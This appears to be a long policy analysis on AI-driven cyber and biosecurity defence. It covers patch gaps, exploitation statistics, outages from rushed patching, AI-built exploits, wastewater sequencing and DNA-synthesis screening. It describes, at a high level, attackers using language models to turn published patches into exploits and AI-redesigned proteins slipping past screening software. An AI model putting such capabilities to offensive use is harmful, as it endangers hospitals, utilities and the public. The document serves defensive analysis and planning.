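According to the 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* by the telecommunications company Verizon, organisations took about 55 days after a patch came out to repair half of the critical flaws that attackers were known to be using. About 8% of these flaws were still open after a year. The 2025 edition examined devices at the edge of a network, such as the gateways through which employees log in from home. Organisations fully repaired about 54% of the flaws in these devices during the year, and the median repair took 32 days.

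These figures cover many kinds of organisation and predate the 2026 surge in flaws found by AI. Hospitals and utilities are probably slower than average to patch equipment that needs a manufacturer's approval. They may be falling further behind, since they now have more patches to install with the same staff.

About half of systems are still vulnerable 55 days after a patch comes out. If attackers strike then, patching would do more harm than good in the earlier break-even example, where attackers find 30% of flaws unaided. Attackers may also need less than 55 days. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026), GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working exploits before users received the update.

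Operators can avoid this problem if they get the patch before the public does. In 2026 the security company Calif used AI to build exploits for two old flaws in PHP, the language behind roughly 70% of websites. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol played a key role in finding them, according to *AI helped discover the PHP vulnerability* (Forlini, 2026). The PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, spent months secretly getting fixes to the largest web hosts before releasing them to everyone on 21 October.

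*PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that the secret largely held and the expected wave of mass attacks did not follow. Suppose, for illustration, that the hosts that patched early ran 60% of all sites, and that half of the others patched in time. Then 80% of sites were safe when attackers could first study the patch, which is enough for patching to help in the break-even example. This shows why a few large operators can make such a difference.

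Whittaker also credits luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit. Amazon saw a few attackers using the flaws before the release, so someone had either found them independently or learned the secret. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on the day of the release (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*). Nine days later, much of the internet was still vulnerable. Some services run versions of PHP that no longer receive support (Tom's Hardware, *Lack of staff and funding*).

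The same method would be hard to use for the image library because, unlike a few large hosts, thousands of hospitals and their suppliers probably can't keep a secret. Even if they could, most would still have to wait for approval and a free hour to install the fix.

### The cost of hurrying

Fast patching can itself take down the systems it protects. In November 2026, a series of failures hit large American organisations within a week. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press article, gives the official explanations:

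| Date | Organisation | What failed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | Email and other workplace tools worldwide | In part, a hidden defect in a network fix |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | Flights across the US, for over four hours | A malfunction in its network |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Payments | A software bug that affected its hardware |
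| 17 November | Apple | App Store, Apple Music and AppleCare | An internal update |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | An internal network for classified information | "Scheduled routine maintenance" |

Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, told Fox News that patching after the PHP alert had caused some systems to "not come back up" as expected, and that this was the reason for the NSA's outage. Both accounts could be true, since the agency could have installed the patches during planned maintenance.

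The evidence for the other cases is weaker. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that banks also linked outages to hurried repairs of AI-found flaws, but JPMorgan publicly mentioned only a software bug. Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage and did not explain what its network fix was for. Nothing in the aviation agency's explanation points to a security patch. The government said there was no sign that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them. The NSA's outage is therefore the only one that a named official has attributed to security patching. *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that former security officials nevertheless consider the danger a general one.

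An operator has to weigh the risk that an untested patch causes an outage against the risk of an attack during testing. Suppose an attack would cost a hospital $5 million, and each day without the patch carries a 0.1% chance of one. Two weeks of testing then add an expected loss of about $70,000. If testing lowers the chance of a $1 million outage from 5% to 1%, it saves an expected $40,000, so the hospital should install the patch at once. If the daily chance of attack is only 0.05%, the expected loss from waiting falls to $35,000 and testing is worthwhile. AI that makes attacks more common therefore pushes operators to skip testing and risk more outages, even if the patches are as good as before.

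Large companies can reduce the risk without waiting long by installing a patch on a few machines, watching them for a day, and then patching the rest. A hospital with one scanner can't do this, so it depends on tests done elsewhere.

### Help for weaker operators

Ee and Kraprayoon describe hospitals, utilities and port authorities as "trailing-edge organizations". They run critical systems but chronically underinvest in security, and they compete for specialists with banks that pay more. For years many were protected because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. Cheap AI attacks could end that protection quickly, but training enough specialists takes years.

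Google's charity, Google.org, pays for part of the help they need. Flynn reports that it has given $36 million to 35 cyber clinics in the US. Most are university programmes where supervised students help secure local organisations for free. The clinics have supported more than 1,250 hospitals, school districts and municipal utilities, an average of about $29,000 per organisation.

The US has roughly 6,000 hospitals, 13,000 school districts and 50,000 community water systems, or 69,000 institutions in total. The clinics have reached under 2% of that number. Many institutions can manage without a clinic, but even if only a third need help, that is 23,000, about 18 times as many as the clinics have supported. Helping all 23,000 once at the same average cost would take about $660 million.

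Helping a utility once may not be enough, because new patches arrive every month. A cybersecurity clinic can leave the utility with a list of its equipment, automatic updates on its office computers and a plan for restoring its data, but someone at the utility still has to deal with the next patch for the chlorine controller. Google's announcement gives the number of institutions supported but no figures on whether they now patch faster.

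Government research addresses another part of the delay, the testing of updates. ARPA-H, the US agency for ambitious health research, is spending more than $40 million on a programme called UPGRADE, which develops tools to find and patch flaws in hospital equipment automatically. One team is building digital twins, which are software copies of a hospital's systems. Engineers could test a scanner update on a good copy without touching the scanner, so a hospital with only one scanner would get something like the trial run that large companies already have. The copy has to behave like the real equipment, including old devices whose manufacturers no longer exist.

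Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to go further and fund both the development of defensive tools and their delivery to those who need them, as the US did with Covid-19 vaccines. They would start with energy, water, transport and communications, and would also consider how long each service takes to recover, since a well-protected power grid might be back within hours while a damaged water plant might take days. They suggest publicly funded engineers who would work on site for operators that can't install new tools themselves. Such an engineer could take the utility's chlorine controller through testing and a planned shutdown, which is help that early access to a model doesn't provide.

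## Whether defence is keeping pace with attack

If societal hardening works, attackers should find it harder to cause serious damage even as their own tools improve. By late 2026, both sides had used capable AI for long enough to affect the statistics. What those statistics show depends on what "keeping pace" means. It could mean that:

- defenders fix flaws faster than attackers find them
- systems stay open to attack for a shorter time
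- fewer attacks succeed
- attacks do less damage.

These can point in different directions. Take an imaginary country in which each flaw that attackers use leads to one break-in for every day that systems stay open to it:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws fixed | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Flaws attackers use | 20 | 28 |
| Days open per flaw | 40 | 30 |
| Break-ins | 800 | 840 |
| Average damage per break-in | $100,000 | $50,000 |
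| Total damage | $80 million | $42 million |

In the second year, defenders fixed twice as many flaws and closed them sooner, but break-ins still rose because attackers used more flaws. Damage almost halved, perhaps because more hospitals could restore their data from backups. If one of the 840 break-ins had shut down a regional power grid for a week, the damage could have been many times higher than in the first year, while the first four rows would have stayed the same.

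Most public statistics cover the first three rows. They count the flaws on record, the flaws attackers use, and the days until attacks begin. They give little information about break-ins and even less about damage, which matters most for a proposal about severe harm.

### Twice as many flaws on record

The public catalogue of CVE numbers grew more than twice as fast in 2026 as in 2025. VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries by 13 November (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. In September, experts had expected about 96,000 by the end of the year (Greig, 2026, *Google*).

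Josh Bressers of VulnCheck says that AI-assisted searching drives "a majority of what we're seeing". Anthropic's large Glasswing project accounts for 442 of the entries, or under 0.5%, so most of the increase comes from other researchers and companies.

Some of the growth comes from changes in how vulnerabilities are recorded. More organisations can now issue CVE numbers, according to the website Zero Day Clock. Some open-source projects also assign them automatically. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ меняет поиск уязвимостей*, reports that about 5,000 of the entries from January to August mention the Linux kernel, and that Google knows of none of these that attackers used as a zero-day.

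A larger catalogue of flaws isn't necessarily bad news, since each one has been made public, usually with a patch. Wilson (2026) argues in *Bug count sounds impressive... but means little* that the number of fixes is misleading, whether it is taken as good or bad news, because some flaws are much easier to exploit than others.

### What a constant share implies

VulnCheck says attackers use about 1.4% of flaws and that this share is stable. If the share stays the same while the total doubles, attackers use twice as many flaws. For example, 1.4% of 48,150 flaws is about 670, and 1.4% of 100,222 is about 1,400. The hospital has to defend itself against all the flaws in use, whatever share of the catalogue they make up.

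The share has fallen over a longer period. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) lists 884 flaws that attackers were first seen using in 2025, or about 1.8% of that year's total. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) lists 495 for the first half of 2026 and puts the share at 1.4%, down from 1.9% a year earlier.

The share may no longer have been 1.4% in November. For it to stay at that level, attackers would have had to start using about 900 more flaws after the end of June, or roughly 200 a month, compared with 83 a month before. By mid-November, they would have used almost 60% more flaws than in all of 2025. At 83 a month, the total by then would be about 860 and the share 0.9%, and the year would end about 12% above 2025.

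The percentage is also a rough measure. VulnCheck divides the 495 flaws by the number of new entries, but some of the 495 are not among those entries, because attackers may start using a flaw years after its publication. Zero Day Clock does not calculate such a percentage, partly because a change in who may issue CVE numbers can lower it without any change in what attackers do.

A low share means that most patches are not urgent, but it is hard for operators to know in advance which ones are. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, recommends looking beyond severity scores to whether attackers already use a flaw, whether they can reach the system, and how much harm a break-in would do. This helps with known attacks, but it does not warn the first victims of a new one.

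### How many flaws attackers use

Organisations that track attacks report very different totals. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counts additions to the list of exploited flaws kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* uses the company's own catalogue, and Zero Day Clock combines several catalogues. The lowest total comes from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), a study of flaws and attacks from January 2025 to August 2026.

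| Count | Period in 2026 | Exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Google Threat Intelligence Group | January to August | 141 |
| Flashpoint | January to June | 239 |
| CISA's list, counted by KBY Technologies | January to 27 November | 324 |
| VulnCheck | January to June | 495 |
| Zero Day Clock | First eight months | 674 |

Google's count covers flaws that became public and that attackers used within the same eight months. VulnCheck also includes older flaws and takes evidence from many more places. According to *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), 79 sources were each the first to report an attack on at least one flaw in the first half of 2026. A third of VulnCheck's cases were in software for managing websites, mostly WordPress add-ons. This helps explain why VulnCheck's share is 1.4% and Google's is only 0.23%, or one flaw in 431.

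The three totals can't be compared with one another, but by each of them attackers are using more flaws than before. Google's monthly average rose from 10.5 exploited flaws in 2025 to about 18 in 2026. CISA's list has grown by 45% more than it did in 2025. VulnCheck's total rose 10% on the previous six months, more slowly than the number of new flaws, which rose 45%.

Counts of published exploit code are less useful. Flashpoint found such code for 19% of the flaws it collected in the first half of 2026, but Peterson (2026) says in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that fake AI-written exploits are now common for well-known flaws. The usual reason VulnCheck's reviewers reject a supposed exploit on the code-sharing site GitHub is that it contains no exploit code.

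### Zero-days and patched flaws

Google's figures also show that zero-days rose from an average of eight a month in 2025 to 11 a month in 2026. There were 22 in August 2026 alone (Mascellino, 2026, *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*). Without August, the 2026 average would be about nine.

The remaining flaws already had patches when attackers used them. Their number rose from about 2.5 a month to seven, which accounts for most of the overall increase. Google suggests that attackers may now find it easier to have AI turn a patch into an exploit than to look for a new flaw.

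One would expect this if defenders often find flaws first but operators install the patches too late. The number of flaws made public doubled while zero-day attacks rose only slightly, which fits the idea that defenders often find them first. But attackers also appear to be making more use of public patches. In the break-even model, that makes the share of systems patched in time even more important.

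Part of the difference may arise because security companies know what to look for once a flaw is public, whereas an attacker can use a zero-day for years before anyone notices. In its review of zero-days in 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group acknowledges that its count may be incomplete. A rise in zero-day attacks could therefore appear in the figures years late or not at all.

The flaws attackers exploit are also more serious than before. Google rated 28 of the 127 it counted in 2025 as high-risk (22%), compared with 75 of the 141 it counted in the first eight months of 2026 (53%), based on the figures in Markovic (2026), *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*. Kelli Vanderlee, who co-wrote the study, told Greig that high-risk flaws have a notable direct effect on security and that attackers can usually exploit them reliably and on a wide scale.

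The number of high-risk flaws made public each month also rose, from 131 in January to 350 in August, according to *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026). These were still only about 3% of all flaws published in August, so an operator who can recognise them needs to patch only a small share of flaws urgently.

### Are the flaws AI finds more dangerous?

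Google compared flaws that AI had "likely" discovered with all others from 2026. Half of the AI-discovered ones allow remote code execution, meaning that an attacker can run commands on the computer from elsewhere, compared with 26% of the others. Antipov gives the full breakdown by Google's own risk ratings:

| Rating | Likely found by AI | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 39% | 69% |
| Medium | 58% | 28% |
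| High | 4% | 3% |

Compared with other flaws, those discovered by AI are more often medium-risk and less often low-risk, but hardly more often high-risk. Google thinks much of the difference comes from how people use the AI agents. Researchers direct them at important targets, such as the boundary between ordinary users and administrators. A human expert who searched only those targets would also find more serious flaws.

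It is also hard to tell which flaws AI found. Cloud companies often fix AI-discovered flaws in their own services without requesting a CVE number, and CVE records have no standard tag for AI discovery. Some of the "others" must therefore be AI-discovered too. If these make up a tenth of that group and half of them allow remote code execution, the share among the remaining flaws would be about 23% instead of 26%, and the true difference would be slightly larger. But people may be less likely to mention AI when a flaw is trivial, which could make the true difference smaller.

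VulnCheck looked instead at whether attackers use these flaws. Garrity combined two lists of 1,061 AI-discovered flaws and found attacks on 14 of them, or 1.3%, almost the same rate as for flaws in general. This fits Google's ratings better than it first seems, since more than half of the flaws attackers use are high-risk, and AI-discovered flaws are about as likely as others to be high-risk. But with only 14 cases, the true rate could easily be 50% lower or 50% higher. Many of the flaws are also recent, so attackers may still start using them.

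One of the 14 was apparently in remote-support software from BeyondTrust, which lets technicians control other people's computers. An AI agent called Hacktron found a flaw that allowed anyone to run commands without logging in, and BeyondTrust released a patch in early February 2026. Four days after the flaw became public, Google saw one group of attackers using it, and within a week there were five more. They stole data and installed programs that mine cryptocurrency. VulnCheck describes a similar case in the messaging software ActiveMQ, where a researcher found a flaw with Claude's help and attackers later used it.

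In both cases a defender found the flaw with AI, and then attackers used it against those who hadn't patched in time. The search may still have done more good than harm, because the attackers might have found the BeyondTrust flaw themselves and used it secretly against every customer. Google calls such cases an early indicator, not an established trend.

### How soon attacks begin

Exposure depends on how quickly attackers act, as well as how quickly operators do. Writing for Google in April 2026, deSouza said the time between a flaw's publication and its use by attackers had "already largely vanished" (*Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*). The security company Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation starts within a week of publication (reported in Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). But VulnCheck's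 median time from publication to exploitation was 80 days in the first half of 2026, down from 120 in 2025.

These figures can't come from the same set of flaws, because if 71% of attacks began within a week, the median would be under a week. VulnCheck's data includes many flaws that attackers began exploiting long after publication. A hospital should probably plan for the shorter time when a flaw is in widely used software that attackers can reach from the internet. It may have much longer to fix a flaw in an obscure program deep inside its network.

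The fall from 120 days to 80 doesn't prove that attackers have become faster, because a rise in the number of new flaws can also lower the figure. Suppose attackers start using 1% of flaws in the first six months after publication and another 1% in the next six. If 20,000 flaws are published every six months, attackers start using 200 newer and 200 older flaws in each period. If 40,000 are published in the latest period, they start using 400 newer flaws and still 200 older ones. The typical flaw they start using is then more recent, although they are no quicker to use any particular flaw.

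Two of Garrity's other figures are evidence against a general acceleration. Attackers used about 200 of the flaws published in the first half of 2026 within 31 days of publication, almost the same as in 2025 and 2024, even though far more flaws were available. Of all the flaws attackers began using in that half-year, about 23% (roughly 116) were in use by the day of publication, down from 29% in 2025 (an average of 128 per half-year). Garrity warns that evidence of attacks often arrives late, so these numbers may still rise.

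Some attacks are very fast. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) describes two flaws in PaperCut's print-management software that attackers were already using in August 2026. Within a day of the flaws' publication, security researchers had used language models to build working exploits. Three days later, another group attacked hundreds of organisations, probably with exploits built the same way. At one organisation, the attackers gained control of the whole network within minutes.

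CISA's updated guidance calls for patching the most dangerous flaws within as little as three days. That is too late to stop an attack that begins within a day, and many hospitals cannot patch even that quickly.

### Attackers who use AI

Google's analysts have looked for signs of AI in individual attacks, because statistics about flaws don't show whether attackers used it. In May 2026 they reported a zero-day exploit and said they had high confidence that AI had helped to find the flaw and write the exploit. They based this on the code, which had over-detailed comments, textbook formatting and a severity rating that the model had made up, according to Axios.

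Attackers who delete clues such as the comments and the invented rating are much harder to identify. John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, thinks there are probably many more AI-built zero-day exploits for each one that Google can trace. That is plausible, but the evidence can't show how many.

It is also unclear how much the defenders achieved in this case. The criminals had planned a large-scale attack, and *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* says only that Google's discovery "may have prevented" it. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the criminals' own mistakes probably also hindered it. A more careful group might have succeeded before Google noticed.

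In November, Google reported the first known system that attackers had used to turn security patches into exploits without a person involved. The operator seemed most interested in French websites, especially in media, entertainment and education. The system's server also held data from victims, so the system was more than an experiment. As of September, Google had seen no fully autonomous attacks of this kind on real targets.

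Google found the system because the operator had left the server exposed, so this case too came from a careless attacker. It shows that such an attack is possible, but not how common such attacks are. According to Riley, autonomous attack tools also leave many traces, which makes them easier to detect for now. A large company with good monitoring can use those traces to spot an attack, but a school with no security staff may miss them.

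The UK's National Cyber Security Centre found in November that AI-assisted attacks had risen but were not novel, as CyberScoop reported. Defenders therefore already know how to stop most of them, although many haven't taken the necessary steps. An old method can still seriously damage a hospital with an old system. The number of attacks also matters, because if attackers make ten times as many attempts and each is half as likely to succeed, five times as many will succeed.

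DeSouza expects AI to eventually make software harder to exploit than ever, but only after a "critical window of risk" in which attackers use AI on systems that nobody has hardened yet. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of two sides searching for flaws, attackers also gain first and defenders later. The figures for 2026 fit the prediction that attackers gain first, but they can't confirm that defenders will gain later, because they would look the same if defenders never did.

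A better test would compare attacks on different kinds of software. If the prediction is right, attacks on heavily hardened programs such as Chrome should become rarer and more expensive, while attacks on neglected software keep rising. If attacks on both rise equally, hardening probably isn't keeping up even where defenders do the most work.

### One model on both sides

Tests of AI models avoid some of these problems because the testers know which flaws exist and see every attempt. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, introduced in October 2026, scored 88.2% on SEC-bench Pro, a test of cybersecurity skills, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model*. Google says the model beats its rivals at finding, exploiting and fixing flaws. The model scored 71.0% on CWE-Bench, the patching test.

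The two scores come from separate tests, which can differ in how hard the flaws are and what counts as success, so the 17-point lower score for repairs does not show that the model is that much worse at them than at other security work. A proper comparison would have the model find, exploit and fix the same set of flaws.

Even then, the two totals would not be enough to work out how many flaws a model can exploit but not fix. Suppose it can exploit 88 of 100 flaws and fix 71. The number it can exploit but not fix could be anywhere from 17, if it can exploit every flaw it can fix, to 29, if it can exploit every flaw it can't fix. Defenders need to know which flaws these are, because the model would help an attacker exploit them but wouldn't help a defender fix them.

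The AI Cyber Challenge measured the gap between finding flaws and fixing them. Its teams had to do both with the same planted flaws, and they left 11 of those they found unpatched. This comes close to comparing attack with defence, but a team could show that it had found a flaw by crashing the program, which is easier than breaking into it.

Repeated attempts can also give attackers an advantage, even when models score equally on attack and defence. If a model builds a working exploit half the time, an attacker who runs it ten times has a 99.9% chance of at least one success, and can see which attempt worked. A defender whose model writes a correct patch half the time is just as likely to get at least one correct patch from ten attempts, but may not know which one it is, because many faulty patches also stop the crash and pass the tests.

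In other ways the tests may be unfair to the defender. An attacker who finds a flaw in a test program doesn't have to get past a firewall or avoid being noticed, as they would in a real network. Tests also usually give both sides the same model at the same time. But Google gave Gemini 4 Carbon to vetted defenders first, so for a while they had a tool that most attackers lacked. On the other hand, a patching test ends when the patch passes, which can be months before a hospital installs it.

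### Attacks that never happened

The main benefit of hardening is that it prevents attacks, but no catalogue lists prevented attacks. If a defender finds a flaw and every operator installs the patch in time, the record contains one more flaw and no attack. The record would be the same if no attacker would have been interested in the flaw anyway.

For example, Google made 1,072 security fixes in Chrome 149 and 150. If attackers would otherwise have used 1.4% of those flaws, the fixes prevented attacks on about 15 of them. At Google's own share of 0.23%, the number is two or three. Both shares describe flaws that became public, whereas attackers would have had to find these on their own, so neither share really applies. The true number could be close to zero, or much higher if attackers target Chrome more often than other programs.

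Google could test whether its Fairwind Program reduces break-ins by admitting organisations in random order and comparing those admitted early with those still waiting. Suppose 5% of such organisations normally suffer a serious break-in each year, and the program halves that. There would be about 16 break-ins among 650 early partners and about 33 in a waiting group of the same size. Chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference, so a single year could be enough to show the benefit.

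This wouldn't work for severe harm, which is too rare. If a country has a 5% chance each year of an attack that shuts down its power grid for weeks, it has a 60% chance of going ten years without one even if its new defences do nothing.

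## Biosecurity tools: detection, screening and response

Google DeepMind is less optimistic about biology than about software. In a 2025 paper, it describes defence as "especially difficult" in biosecurity and says that biological research appears strongly offence-dominant, meaning that the same effort helps an attacker more than a defender. It also notes that infections can spread from person to person and that the barrier to entry is relatively low. The paper doesn't measure the balance between offence and defence, and it acknowledges significant uncertainty about how much AI adds to biological risk. But a comparison with software gives good reasons to think that defenders are worse off in biology.

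### No remote updates for people

A repaired version of the medical image library can reach millions of phones overnight. A vaccine is the closest thing to a patch for a person, but somebody has to make each dose, keep it cold, take it to a clinic and inject it into someone who agrees to it.

Designing the Moderna Covid-19 vaccine took very little of the time needed to make it available. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020, and Moderna and US government scientists had settled on a design two days later. The US authorised the vaccine on 18 December, 340 days after that. If AI had designed it instantly, people would have got it about two days earlier.

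Vaccine testing is hard to speed up because researchers have to wait for volunteers' immune systems to respond, and often for enough volunteers to catch the disease. Doctors also can't reverse an injection, whereas a programmer can run a software patch on millions of inputs in an hour and withdraw it if something goes wrong.

Delay also does more harm, because a pathogen copies itself. If infections double every four days, 100 infections become about 18,000 in a month. Some malicious programs copy themselves too, but an update can stop them on every computer that installs it.

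Physical limits slow attackers as well. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) points out that progress in biology depends on laboratories, materials and manufacturing, which AI can't replace. Attackers depend on them too. According to Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace*, AI has designed working viruses that infect bacteria, but scientists still had to build and test them in a laboratory.

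Some defences work against many pathogens at once. For example, clean indoor air and good masks can reduce the spread of a respiratory virus that nobody has identified yet. OpenAI's plan includes both measures, but Google DeepMind's 2025 paper doesn't list either.

### Scanning the news

The paper gives the example of EPIWATCH, which scans public sources in dozens of languages. AI picks out reports that may describe an outbreak, such as an article about a cluster of unexplained pneumonia, and analysts check them.

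This is cheap and can cover countries with few laboratories, but the system can only find what somebody has already noticed and written about. HealthMap, a similar system in Boston, issued an alert about the pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 30 December 2019, about two weeks after hospitals there began treating patients. A government can also delay the alarm by silencing doctors, and journalists have nothing to report while a virus spreads for a long time before causing symptoms.

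### Looking for growth in sewage

Sewage contains traces of viruses from people who haven't seen a doctor. Metagenomic sequencing reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample, so it can find a virus that nobody was looking for.

Hardly any of the genetic fragments in wastewater come from viruses that infect people, which makes detection difficult. Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues, in *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, combined sequencing data with infection rates to estimate each virus's share of the fragments. In data from Southern California, only about one fragment in 16 million came from the Covid-19 virus in a week when 1% of people caught it.

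A growing outbreak still leaves a recognisable pattern. If infections double every four days, the virus's share of the fragments in a sample rises about 3.4-fold each week. A laboratory might count 3 fragments in the first week, then 10, 34 and 114 in the next three. Gut bacteria and plant viruses from food don't normally keep growing like that, so even an unknown fragment would stand out.

Suppose the laboratory raises an alarm once it has seen 100 fragments of the virus in total. If it reads *n* fragments a week, and the virus makes up a share *r* of them when 1% of people catch it in a week, the alarm comes when the percentage of people infected so far reaches about

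100 / (*n* × *r*)

Reading ten times as many fragments therefore means that the alarm comes when a tenth as many people have been infected. The number of days gained is the doubling time multiplied by log₂ of the increase in sequencing. For a city of one million people and a four-day doubling time, the Southern California estimate gives:

| Fragments read per week | People infected before the alarm | Days gained |
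|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 10,000 | – |
| 3.4 billion | 5,000 | 4 |
| 17 billion | 1,000 | 13 |
| 170 billion | 100 | 27 |

If infections doubled every eight days instead, the days gained would be twice as many. Lowering the threshold from 100 fragments to ten would also bring the alarm forward by 13 days, but would increase the risk of a false alarm.

Grimm and colleagues estimated that a single site would cost $271,000 a year for the first row and $7.87 million a year for the last. Sequencing has become cheaper since then, but each further gain still requires several times as much sequencing.

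The estimates also vary widely from place to place. With data from Ohio, the laboratory would need 260 billion fragments a week just to match the first row, and matching the last would cost over $1 billion a year. Sewers differ in how much rainwater they carry and how long waste takes to arrive, and laboratories prepare samples differently. The signal is noisy even in one place. *Early detection of local SARS-CoV-2 outbreaks by wastewater surveillance* (Nauta, McManus and colleagues, 2023) found in a simulation that the amount of virus in sewage varies even when the number of infected people stays the same.

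Laboratories can save money by using probes that pull out the genetic material of chosen viruses before sequencing. In Southern California, this would cut the cost in the last row to $287,000. But the probes only work for the chosen viruses, and they may make the laboratory less likely to notice an unknown one.

Sampling wastewater from aircraft instead of cities can help without that drawback. *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses* (McLaren, 2026) reports that human viruses are about 13 times more abundant in aircraft wastewater than in city wastewater. At the same infection rate, that would allow detection about 15 days earlier in the example. Aircraft also carry the travellers who take a new virus from one country to another.

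### What sequencing has found so far

The largest public collection of untargeted wastewater sequencing data comes from CASPER, a network of American laboratories. Justen, Rushford and colleagues (2026), in *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States*, describe 1,206 samples from 27 sites that serve 13 million people. The data matched the rise and fall of Covid-19, influenza A and RSV (another common respiratory virus) measured by other methods.

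SecureBio Detection (2026), a non-profit partner of CASPER formerly called the Nucleic Acid Observatory, reports that the network had found measles 21 times by March. The first time, there was a single case among more than a million people. The group doesn't know how often the sequencing missed measles in its cities, so this one success doesn't show that the method can usually find a single case. In Missouri, according to PREreview, 78 weekly samples also revealed H5N1 bird flu in spring 2024, when it was spreading among American dairy cattle.

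All of these viruses were already known. No public record shows that the network has discovered a new human pathogen before doctors did, perhaps because none was present in those cities.

The group's software also looks for signs of genetic engineering by searching for chimeras, fragments in which part of a known virus is joined to something else. By July 2025 it had searched 892 billion pairs of fragments and flagged 413 chimeras (Nucleic Acid Observatory, 2025). The group classed 43 as "benign positives", presumably engineered material with a harmless purpose.

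People have to check what the software flags, and the growing volume of data threatened to overwhelm them. SecureBio Detection now gives flagged fragments to frontier AI models, with a search tool and written criteria. The models settle the clear cases, which has cut the human work by about 80%. This is the strongest example so far of AI making early detection easier in practice, though the group does not report how often the models dismiss a real threat.

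Speed matters as much as sensitivity. The network's fastest result was a measles detection, which it reported to a local health partner seven days after collecting the sample. SecureBio Detection thinks it could eventually cut this to three days with enough funding. If infections double every four days, saving those four days would help as much as doubling the amount of sequencing.

### Who acts on an alarm

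Philanthropy pays for most of this work. In 2025 the Nucleic Acid Observatory received $3.03 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy to expand its wastewater sequencing to three large runs a week. The Institute for Progress wants the US government to build a national system for up to $100 million a year, or about 30 cents per American. At the Southern California prices, $100 million would pay for about 370 sites with the sensitivity in the table's first row, but only 12 with the sensitivity in its last row.

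The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, would be the natural operator. Its existing wastewater system covers over 100 million people, according to rebuilding.tech's *Accelerating the Defensive Deployment of Pathogen Sequencing*, but doesn't yet routinely use metagenomic sequencing. The National Academies' *Increasing the Utility of Wastewater-based Disease Surveillance for Public Health Action* (2024) warns that monitoring for new threats is much more uncertain than monitoring for familiar ones. It expects the search for a new threat to start after an event such as an outbreak elsewhere, which would lose much of the early warning that metagenomic sequencing is supposed to provide.

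Officials also have to decide whether an alarm is real. If 100 sites each report once a week and one report in 1,000 is a false alarm, the country gets about five false alarms a year. *High-throughput sequencing reveals the virome characteristics of wastewater in Gansu Province, China* recommends taking another sample and confirming the result with a different method. This check is sensible but uses up some of the days gained.

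Detecting an outbreak early is most useful when a vaccine or treatment already exists. In 2013 Israel found poliovirus in the sewage of the town of Rahat and gave children an oral vaccine before the virus had paralysed anyone. A new virus may have no vaccine and, at first, no test. Contact tracers could follow up 100 infected people far more easily than 10,000. But sewage doesn't show who is infected, so a health department would first need a test for the virus and enough staff to use it.

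### Screening orders for DNA

Screening DNA orders can stop some attacks before anyone is infected, which neither of the paper's two biosecurity tools can do. Many researchers order DNA from companies that make it. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, use software to compare each order with lists of known pathogens and toxins. If there is a match, staff can ask the customer what the DNA is for and refuse the order.

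AI makes those lists less reliable, because it can help design sequences that aren't on them. Wittmann and colleagues, led by researchers at Microsoft, tested this in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, 2025). They had AI redesign 72 proteins of concern and ran the results through four screening programs. The programs recognised the natural versions well but missed many of the redesigned ones. After the researchers worked with the programs' developers on an update, the programs flagged on average about 97% of the designs judged most likely to still work.

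The study was done entirely on computers, so it doesn't show how many of the designs would have been dangerous. But the response to it shows that the software argument can work for this part of biosecurity. The researchers kept the weakness confidential while the developers prepared a patch, as in an embargo on a software flaw. Only a limited number of companies then had to install the patch, and no one needed to be vaccinated.

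Even the best screening covers only orders placed with companies that use it, and membership of the consortium is voluntary. Google DeepMind supports a US bill that would make screening mandatory, but Congress had not passed it by July 2026, according to AI News' *Examining Google DeepMind AI bioresilience push* (2026).

Google DeepMind is also trying to adapt its SynthID watermark to biological sequences. The company's *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026) says this could help DNA companies look for risky AI-generated sequences. However, a watermark would show where a sequence came from but not whether it is dangerous, and most sequences designed with AI are probably meant for harmless research. Sequences made with models whose developers don't adopt the watermark would also lack it. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) counts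 open models among the gaps that no single measure can close.

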